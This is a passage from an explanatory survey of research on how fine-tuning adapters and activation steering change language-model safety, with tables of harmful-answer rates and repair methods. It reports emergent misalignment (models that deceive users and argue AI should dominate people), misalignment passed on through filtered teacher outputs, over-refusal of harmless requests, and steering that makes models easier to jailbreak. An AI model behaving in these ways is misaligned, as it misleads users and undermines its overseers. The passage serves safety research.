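The rates varied widely between datasets. On AdvBench, the Llama model's rate was 85.6 per cent after training on OpenHermes, a general collection of instructions, but only 0.8 per cent after training to sort news articles by topic. The three general instruction datasets averaged 53 per cent, and the other nine, mostly quizzes, averaged 13 per cent. Four of the 12 datasets did not raise the Qwen model's rate on AdvBench. The support company's free-text answers resemble the instruction datasets more than the quizzes, so its risk may be closer to the higher average.

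The small size of an adapter gave no protection. Aliev and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the Llama model on four of the datasets, and harmful answers averaged 14.6 per cent, against 21.8 per cent with LoRA. However, this comparison gives a harmful rate of 8.6 per cent for the adapter trained on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the main results give between 20.0 and 41.7 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

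### A milder result from Canada

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much smaller changes. They trained four chat models on five harmless datasets, using adapters of rank 16 and 64 on either the query and value matrices or every weight matrix. They saved each model after each of five epochs, which gave 400 versions, and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers also measured how well each version had learned its task, because a developer would normally pick the one that performs best.

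Harmful answers mostly became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, while accuracy on the task usually kept rising. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model had become less safe on average. Nobody knows yet why safety recovers. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers for the most accurate version of each model.

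| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Two figures stand out, both for Qwen models trained on ARC, where every correct answer is a single letter. These models overfitted to that format and gave one-letter answers to the safety questions too. Replying "C" to a question about how to make a poison gives the user no dangerous information, yet Llama Guard classified many such replies as unsafe. The 48.7 per cent therefore reflects the model's lost ability to hold a conversation more than any increase in how dangerous it was.

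The choice of judge also affected the result. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful after the fifth epoch than after the first. A second judge, which checks only whether a model complies or refuses, recorded more compliance. Both results could be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe, general information. Even with a single judge, the result could depend on the benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful rate was well below its original level on one benchmark and above it on another. Earlier work from the same group had found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can substantially alter such measurements.

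### What remains of the earlier claims

Given the Canadian study, a claim about lost safety is hard to accept if it rests on one version of a model, one judge and one set of questions. *HyperSafe* used three benchmarks, but it reports no check on whether the answers made sense, and several of its datasets have multiple-choice answers. The Qwen model showed some of its highest rates of harmful answers after training on one of these, a quiz about everyday physics. Some of the answers judged harmful may have been meaningless fragments. Training lasted three epochs, so it may also have stopped soon after the peak that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed.

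That can't explain all the increases, because several of the largest in *HyperSafe* followed training on free-text instructions, where one-letter replies are unlikely. Harmless training probably did weaken refusals in those models. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that harmless training usually weakens refusals, or that it does so by a predictable amount.

Other results are just as mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially lowered the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. In the Canadian study, the same dataset raised the rate in Llama 3.1 8B only from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) mixed in unsafe examples because the effect of harmless data was too inconsistent to study reliably.

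Training an adapter on harmless data can make a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples for one epoch. Llama 3.2 3B went from refusing 82 of 100 harmful requests to refusing 95, while Qwen3 4B went from 100 to 99. *HyperSafe* also used Alpaca, but its Llama model's rate of harmful responses on AdvBench rose from 0.2 to 9.6 per cent.

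The support company therefore can't assume that harmless data will produce a safe adapter. It has to put the same harmful requests to the model before and after training, use more than one benchmark, and read a sample of the answers. It needs these checks even though it plans only a single pass over the data, because harm in the Canadian study was highest in the first two epochs.

When refusals weaken after training on harmless data, the model may still detect that a request is harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of the activations can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after such training. In that case, the adapter has changed how the model responds to harmful requests but not its ability to recognise them, much as suppressing French left the model able to understand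 it.

### Teaching refusals with an adapter

Developers can also use adapters to make a model safer. Training a model to reason through hard problems often weakens its refusals, and safety training afterwards tends to remove some of the new reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this loss. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals.

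Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. A rank-one adapter on the MLPs made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, though they did slightly worse on a few tests. In the largest model, adapting only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as adapting all of them.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing requires a change in very few directions, while full fine-tuning disturbs many. They analysed a simplified linear model in which the old ability and the new task use separate directions. With a rank at least as high as the new task needs, the damage to the old ability is at most about

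excess rank / intrinsic dimension of the old ability

as a share of the error of a model that has learned nothing. The excess is the adapter's rank minus the rank that the new task needs, and the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. Suppose refusal needs rank one and the developer chooses rank eight, an excess of seven. If the old ability has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, as in one of their simulations, the damage is at most about 6 per cent. At 15.5, the limit is 45 per cent.

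The advantage disappeared when they gave safety training to Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They argue that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension. But this model was also much smaller than the others, so size could be the reason. The support company also uses an ordinary chat model, so it shouldn't count on the same benefit. A low rank isn't a safeguard either, because if one direction is enough to add refusals, one is presumably enough to weaken them.

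### Emergent misalignment

Flawed training data can do broader damage. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, deceived users and argued that AI should dominate people, even on prompts unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained no instructions to behave this way. Others have since produced it in several model families by fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice, or on encouragement to take risks.

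In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) investigated where the bad behaviour spreads. They wrote 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each dataset had 4,100 training examples with confident, harmful answers. In one example, a user who feels better asks about stopping an antidepressant and is told to go ahead. They trained LoRA adapters on these datasets for models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

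A second language model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded replies such as a stray "C". On a sample of 400 replies, these judgements matched a human's 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of misaligned replies rose from 6.7 per cent to an average of 83.3 per cent on prompts for advice and critique in medicine and sport. This average includes prompts like those in the training data, so it overstates how far the behaviour spread to unrelated prompts.

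Misalignment spread more easily across topics than across tasks. A model trained on bad medical advice would tend to give bad financial advice more readily than it would write misleading medical summaries. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. The prompt mattered too, since a question about a risky investment leaves more room for a plausible bad answer than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

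Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences to study the spread of misalignment under tighter control. Misalignment spread further between topics when the model had learned the task well. They suggest that a model that has learned a task well uses the same computation for every topic, so changing that computation for one topic affects the others.

Further training on good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it.

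Customer support is largely advice, so the support company should check its examples for bad advice, such as telling customers to turn off two-step login because it is a nuisance. But these experiments used only bad answers for training, so they don't show what a few careless ones among 3,000 would do.

### Harmless answers from a misaligned model

Even good answers can pass on misalignment if a misaligned model generated them. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's output picks up traits of the teacher that have no visible connection to that output. In an earlier experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

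Askin and colleagues tested this using their misaligned Llama models as teachers. The teachers answered ordinary prompts, a strict filter removed any bad answers, and fresh copies of the original model, the students, trained on the rest. The students' rate of misaligned replies rose from 6.7 to 57.6 per cent. When the teachers answered only mathematics problems, it still rose to 25.6 per cent. Subtly bad advice that the filter missed might explain the first increase, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the second.

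The ordinary prompts don't seem to cause the misalignment, since training misaligned students on an aligned teacher's answers to the same prompts brought them back close to the original model's level. The student and teacher in these experiments started from the same model, but some researchers have also reported transfer between different models.

This matters to a company that uses a language model to write its training examples. When the support company moves to a new model, it might want to train the new adapter on the old assistant's replies. It should first check the old assistant for misalignment, because reading the replies may not reveal it.

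### Safe LoRA

The simplest precaution is to include refusals in the training data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a few hundred safety examples made instruction-tuned models safer. Other methods correct the adapter itself.

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) needs no training data. It uses the difference in weights between a model's base version, from before post-training, and its finished chat version to define a safety subspace, a set of directions associated with safety training. For each adapted matrix, the method projects the adapter's change onto this subspace, keeping only the part that lies within it. If the projected change differs too much from the original, the method uses the projected one instead.

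Suppose a change has only two entries and the safety subspace is the line along (1, 0). The change (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the method leaves this change alone. The change (1, 2) has the projection (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.45, so the method replaces it with the projection, which sets the second entry to zero. If the company's adapter used that entry to keep answers brief, it loses that behaviour.

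The difference between the base and chat versions also includes everything else the model learned in post-training, such as how to follow instructions, so the subspace is only a rough stand-in for safety. That may be why the results vary so much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared plain LoRA with the most accurate and the safest versions that Safe LoRA produced.

| Model and training data | Plain LoRA, accuracy / harmful | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
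|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

In the first row, harmful answers fall by half while accuracy drops by less than one point, but improving safety by a further 0.7 points lowers accuracy by 18 points. In the last row, even the safest version of Safe LoRA makes the model worse on both measures.

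### SaLoRA and GuardSpace

SaLoRA, from 2025, works during training. It uses harmful prompts to find the directions in which the original model represents its safety behaviour, and a fixed matrix then removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds. For a single direction v of length one, the adapter's product BA becomes

BA − v(vᵀBA)

This is the formula for ablation, applied only to the adapter, so the adapter can't change the original model's activity along v.

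Safe LoRA keeps the part of a change that lies inside its safety directions, whereas SaLoRA keeps the part that lies outside its own. The methods conflict less than this suggests, because Safe LoRA takes its directions from a difference in weights and SaLoRA takes them from activations on harmful prompts. Still, "safety subspace" evidently has no single agreed meaning.

When Li and colleagues trained two models on harmless Alpaca data using SaLoRA, both refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. With plain LoRA, the models already refused 95 and 99 respectively, so there was little room for improvement.

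*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts the adapter's input instead of its output. It changes BA to BAP, where P is a matrix that removes every direction in which a sample of harmful prompts produced activations. For those prompts the adapter receives zero and adds nothing, whatever it has learned. A new harmful prompt gets the same protection only if its activations stay within the sampled directions. GuardSpace also builds the starting adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, and freezes the rest. With Llama 2 7B Chat and GSM8K, it had an average harmful score of 3.6 per cent and an accuracy of 28.0 per cent, compared with 14.4 and 26.0 per cent for AsFT, an earlier method.

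### CSULoRA's partial correction

CSULoRA, a method from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, starts from the same difference in weights as Safe LoRA but avoids its all-or-nothing choice. It finds the main directions of that difference on the input and output sides of each matrix. It then splits a finished adapter's change into four parts, which lie within those directions on both sides, the input side only, the output side only, or neither side.

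The method keeps the first part whole and shrinks the others. For each, it looks for a value x that stays close to the original value a but is also small, by minimising (x − a)² + λx². The solution is x = a/(1 + λ). The penalty λ depends on how much of the change the part accounts for:

λ = E / (E₁ + 0.05 × E_total)

Here E is the part's energy, the sum of its squared entries, and E₁ is the energy of the part that the method keeps whole. Suppose the four parts have energies of 40, 20, 10 and 30, and the method keeps the first whole. The denominator is 40 + 5 = 45, so the penalties for the other three are 0.44, 0.22 and 0.67. The method multiplies those parts by 0.69, 0.82 and 0.60. If a single part outside the safety directions held all the energy, λ would be 20 and about 5 per cent of that part would survive. Finally, the method finds the closest change with the adapter's original rank,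 so the company can store and load the corrected adapter like any other.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters to follow detailed instructions, using data in which 5 per cent of the examples were unsafe. The table gives the task score and the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, task | Llama 3.2 3B, not refused | Gemma 3 4B, task | Gemma 3 4B, not refused |
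|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| SaLoRA | 81.6 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 54.6 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA was the only one of the three repairs that worked on both models. It raised the task score slightly on Gemma but lowered it by 3.8 points on Llama, leaving 60 per cent of the adapter's gain over the original model. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama, so a developer can't assume that its results on one model will hold on another.

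The safety figures come from a program that searches for common refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a failure, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous answers from useless ones. The unsafe examples also make this a harsher test than the support company's data would, and there may be little for a repair that succeeds here to fix in an adapter trained only on harmless text.

### HyperSafe's separate safety network

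Aliev and colleagues leave the adapted model unchanged and attach a small second network that reads the model's activations on each prompt and produces a score between 0 and 1. The program returns a refusal if the score is above 0.5. Otherwise, the adapted model answers as usual.

A developer would normally have to train such a network for every adapter. HyperSafe avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights. HyperSafe runs 50 prompts from the new task through the adapted model, averages the activations at each layer, and passes the averages to the hypernetwork, which generates the safety network in less than a minute. To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues needed 18 adapted models, each with a safety network trained in the ordinary way.

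For 12 datasets that the hypernetwork had not seen in training, harmful answers fell below 1 per cent on all three benchmarks. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3 to 68.5 per cent with Llama and from 73.0 to 72.8 per cent with Qwen. The loss varied by dataset, and the Llama model lost about 3.5 points on both news classification and one of the instruction datasets. A different repair, which briefly trains the adapted model on a single safety example, cut the Llama model's average accuracy to 54.0 per cent.

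The harmless prompts in these tests came from the training tasks, and few of them sound dangerous. A model might refuse a harmless request that does sound dangerous, such as a customer's question about how to kill a frozen process, but the tests don't show how often.

The safety network also takes up memory. It has 3 to 4 per cent as many weights as the model, which is about 0.5 to 0.6 GB for an 8-billion-weight model, several times the size of the adapter it protects. If each of the support company's 100 customers needed a separate network, the networks would take up roughly 48 to 64 GB, compared with 24.8 GB for the shared model and all 100 adapters.

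## What else changes when a feature is suppressed?

The direction the support company measured for French may also encode part of another behaviour, such as politeness or the habit of giving examples. Suppressing French would then weaken that behaviour too. Suppression involves no training, however, so the company can't teach the model bad advice by using it.

Much of the evidence on side effects comes from amplifying features and applies only partly to suppression. Amplification pushes every activation towards the feature, even activations that contained none of it. Subtracting a fixed amount carries some of the same risk, while ablation tends to disturb unrelated text less.

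### Anthropic's test of 29 features

An early test, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), amplified and suppressed 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers took the features from an autoencoder and added each one's direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a factor between −20 and 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU held up at factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. At the extremes, the model was sometimes unusable.

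The researchers tested features within the safe range using BBQ, a question set that measures nine kinds of social bias. One feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. Turning it down lowered both scores. The drop in age bias is welcome, but nobody would have predicted it from the feature's label. On questions about immigration, adjusting a feature for opposition to abortion changed the answers by 21.6 per cent, while adjusting one for concern about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent.

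These were all multiple-choice tests, and the researchers estimated each result from ten answers per question, so they could have missed small effects. In preliminary experiments, they also tried changing the model's political answers with prompts, which had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. A written instruction to avoid French could therefore have side effects too.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

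In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours of an assistant, including empathy, giving minimal answers, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they computed a direction from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They kept a direction for steering only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 52 directions in Gemma 3 4B, 52 in Gemma 3 12B and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B. They still counted the remaining behaviours as possible side effects.

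The experiment turned behaviours both up and down. For each direction, the researchers found the widest range of strengths around zero at which the text did not become repetitive or improbable, and picked five evenly spaced strengths within it. The model answered 96 prompts four times at each strength. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against strength, then averaged the slopes over all prompts. If the empathy score rises from 2.0 at the bottom of the range for initiative to 2.5 at the top, initiative has a side effect of +0.5 on empathy.

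Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, an average of 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range, but the strongest in Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. The number of side effects varied a good deal. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative (offering help the user didn't ask for) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

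One pattern, which ranges from terse answers to elaborate ones with examples, background and unrequested suggestions, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in all three models. If the support company suppressed initiative to stop its assistant recommending extra products, the replies would probably also lose some of their examples and explanations. That might not matter to a company that wants two-sentence answers.

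Ong and colleagues tested whether longer answers had earned higher scores on many behaviours at once. Length explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in the effects, and the pattern remained after they corrected the scores for length. The scoring system alone doesn't produce the pattern either, because the strongest pattern in answers from the unsteered models covered only about a tenth of the variance. But roughly half of the significant effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed the pattern from the data, and a developer who checks only whether answers have become longer or shorter will miss those effects.

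Fitting one straight line assumes that turning a behaviour down is the exact reverse of turning it up. The line fitted significantly badly for 12 to 23 per cent of prompts, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, although the curves were slight. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to suppression, but they don't separate its effects from those of amplification. The scores are also less certain than one might expect from their number. A second AI judge ranked answers almost the same way as the first, but one researcher's ratings of samples for 15 behaviours matched the judge's ranking closely enough on only four.

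### Why similar directions can have opposite effects

The cosine between two directions is the obvious predictor of side effects, but it predicted them poorly in Ong and colleagues' data. It explained 6 per cent of the variance in side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1 per cent in Gemma 3 12B and 19 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. The best of several refined versions reached 23 per cent. So even if the cosine between French and politeness is close to zero, suppressing French could still make the company's assistant ruder.

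Part of the problem is that a cosine is symmetric:

cos(a, b) = cos(b, a)

Any method that predicts the same effect of French on politeness as of politeness on French will be wrong for some pairs of behaviours. Among the pairs that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent did so with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room to mention a few doubts, but mentioning many doubts leaves less room for other content.

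The opposite signs are unlikely to be noise. When the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, the opposite signs reappeared in both halves for 95 to 100 per cent of these pairs.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the behaviour a developer steers differently from the behaviour that might change. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model, compared with about 128,000 answers for the full experiment, and works as follows:

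1. Record the activations at the layer where the steering would take place and at a second layer four or five layers later. Have the judge score each answer on every behaviour.
2. For each behaviour j, train a probe rⱼ, a list of weights that estimates the behaviour's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For a steering direction vᵢ, compute the forecast rⱼ · (Wvᵢ).

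Wvᵢ estimates what the added direction becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how that affects behaviour j. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for French and W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Then Wv = (1, −0.2). If the probe for politeness is (0.5, 1), the forecast is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so adding French should increase politeness and subtracting it should reduce politeness. The reverse forecast, for the effect of politeness on French, uses a different direction and a different probe, so it can have the opposite sign.

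The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had held back. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, it correctly predicted whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease 68 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78 per cent in Gemma 3 12B and 71 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58 per cent of the time.

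However, the plain cosine scored 66, 75 and 67 per cent on its own largest predictions, which was within statistical error of the forecast's scores. The forecast was better at ranking all the side effects of a new direction, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. It also covers behaviours that have a probe but no reliable steering direction.

The forecasting method is much weaker at finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its forecasts included only about a fifth of them, although it correctly predicted the direction of change for at least 90 per cent of those. How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself, because some behaviours respond to almost any steering. A developer who already has measurements from other steering directions can find the large effects better by averaging those measurements.

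The support company could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but a small predicted change would not justify skipping a test. If the company used ablation, the predicted changes would reverse sign in any reply with a negative component along v, because ablation raises that component to zero. Ong and colleagues tested only fixed shifts.

### Lost accuracy and incoherent text

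The largest accuracy losses come from a study that only turned features up. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that were active when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused a dangerous request. To try to make the model safer, they then clamped one of these features to a high value on every token. The table gives percentages, with refusals measured on the Wild Guard benchmark.

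| Strength of the refusal feature | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The lost accuracy is more surprising than the extra refusals of harmless requests. The researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a question from the accuracy tests. It got more of them wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, so the loss is not specific to refusal. With that feature amplified, the model described Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off at a milder setting, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent.

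Setting a feature to zero should have much smaller side effects than amplifying it, because tokens without the feature are unchanged. The large negative values that researchers use for unlearning are closer to amplification in this respect.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a refusal feature is slightly active even on ordinary questions. They multiplied the feature's natural strength instead of setting it to a fixed value, so the intervention would have no effect wherever the strength was zero. Multiplying by 100 barely changed accuracy on MMLU, but multiplying by 250 reduced it to 43.7 per cent. Ablation would therefore have some effect even on harmless questions, but it would only remove a signal so weak that amplifying it a hundredfold barely changed accuracy.

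A direct comparison of amplification and suppression also favours suppression. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, turned six traits up and down, including humour, flattery and chronic helplessness, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored each answer for coherence. Turning a trait up made the text incoherent at lower strengths and more abruptly than turning it down did. Suppression also reduced coherence, but mainly when it was too strong.

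In Qwen, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than half a per cent for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the written answers had already broken down. This casts some doubt on the range of −5 to 5 in Anthropic's study, because that range was based on multiple-choice accuracy. The support company's replies are free text, so the company should read a sample of them at each strength it considers.

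### Reducing unnecessary refusals

A chat model may refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request sounds dangerous. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé reduced this excessive refusal in four chat models with up to 8 billion weights. They tested five steering methods and checked whether each damaged the model's general abilities, its refusal of openly harmful requests, or its refusal of harmful requests when someone tries to get around it.

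Steering mostly succeeded in getting models to answer harmless requests that sound suspicious. The most effective method raised the share that Llama 3.2 3B answered from 68 to 100 per cent. General knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly stayed close to their original levels. The clear exception was a vector trained directly on compliant answers, which cut Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 per cent. The refusal rate for openly harmful requests fell by at most 10 percentage points.

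The third test revealed a safety problem that had not appeared in the first two. The steered models were consistently easier to manipulate with prompts designed to get around refusal, even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé suggest that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a shift that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised ones.

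Steering a trait unrelated to refusal can also weaken or strengthen refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* by turning traits up and down in six models. In five of them, the overlap between a trait's direction and the model's refusal direction predicted the effect well. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their three models. The two studies measured different things, since Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to adversarial prompts, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly a model refused across mostly ordinary prompts. Until someone resolves the disagreement, low overlap with the refusal direction is not enough to call a direction safe.

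Li and colleagues also removed the overlapping part from each vector before using it. In the five larger models, this reduced the average effect on safety by only about 15 to 25 per cent. After suppressing French, the support company should run the same safety tests on its model as it would on a new adapter.

### Directions chosen for their measured effects

Some side effects arise because a feature's direction doesn't do what its label suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) therefore chose directions based on their effects, which they measured with a sparse autoencoder. They tested this method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), only for making the model write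 more about a topic.

They first added a vector to the activations and had the model write short texts. They ran these texts through the unsteered model and the autoencoder, and compared the average strength of every feature with its average in texts written without steering. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes in all features, y, from a steering vector x:

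y = xM + b

The constant b contains the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector. To target feature j, they took the column of M for that feature, Mⱼ, and combined it with a correction:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term strengthens the target, and the second pushes against the common side effects.

Chalnev and colleagues had a language model score the steered texts for topic coverage and coherence, then multiplied the two scores. With each method at its best strength, SAE-TS averaged 0.36 over nine topics, compared with 0.22 for differences between average activations and 0.13 for plain autoencoder features. For French, one of the nine topics, the scores were 0.32, 0.27 and 0.06 respectively. Unsteered text scored only 0.64 for coherence, so 0.36 is better than it looks. SAE-TS therefore balanced topic and coherence better than the other two methods, but the combined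 score doesn't measure how many other behaviours changed.

To suppress a feature, a developer should change the sign of only the first term, giving −Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖. Subtracting s would also reverse the correction, adding to the common side effects. The formula might still predict suppression less accurately, because Chalnev and colleagues fitted it to vectors that turn features up.

### Steering three attention heads

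Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream amplifies a lot of unrelated information, so they looked for the place where a trait enters it. In both of their main models, much of it came from three attention heads in a single layer. (An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.)

They then compared steering these heads with steering elsewhere in the model. To test suppression, they prompted the model to show a trait and steered against it. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A higher score means the method could suppress the trait further while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100.

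| Where the steering takes place | Humour | Helplessness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| Residual stream after attention | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Output of the whole attention module | 89.1 | 95.3 |
| Three attention heads | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Across both models, editing the three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 tests, and the four exceptions all came from turning harmful traits up. But for the two traits in the table, most of the improvement came from moving the edit from after the MLP to just after attention, which is much simpler than finding the right heads. This conflicts with Adila and colleagues' advice to edit the stream after the whole layer. Editing there seems to harm the text more, at least for personality traits.

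The researchers also found such heads in Gemma 3 12B and in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, but there they were spread over several layers, so the method may be more complicated in larger models. They studied only personality and style, so the company would have to check whether a few heads also determine the language of a reply.

### Steering only when necessary

O'Brien and colleagues achieved the largest reduction in side effects by switching the steering off for most prompts. The program amplified the refusal feature only when a separate classifier judged the prompt harmful. With the feature clamped to 12, the results changed as follows.

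| | Not steered | Always steered | Steered only on prompts classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

Conditional steering avoided about 92 per cent of the loss on MMLU, all of the loss on GSM8K and 95 per cent of the extra refusals of harmless requests. It kept about three quarters of the improvement in refusing harmful ones. The other quarter was lost because the classifier let some harmful prompts through, and people can write prompts to deceive a classifier too. The classifier in this test was a 7-billion-weight model, which is larger than Phi-3 Mini and needed more computing power.

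The support company's version would have far fewer side effects, because a small program can recognise French and switch on the suppression only when a reply turns French. English replies would then be unaffected, except when the program occasionally mistakes English for French.

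## Can feature suppression prevent or undo unwanted lessons of fine-tuning?

Suppose the staff who wrote the support company's 3,000 example answers agreed with every complaint, even unfounded ones. An adapter trained on those answers would learn to be brief, but probably also to flatter customers. The company could suppress flattery whenever the adapted model runs, or it could intervene during training to keep the adapter from learning it. Researchers have tried both, mostly on emergent misalignment, where training a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others.

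### Ten features in GPT-4o

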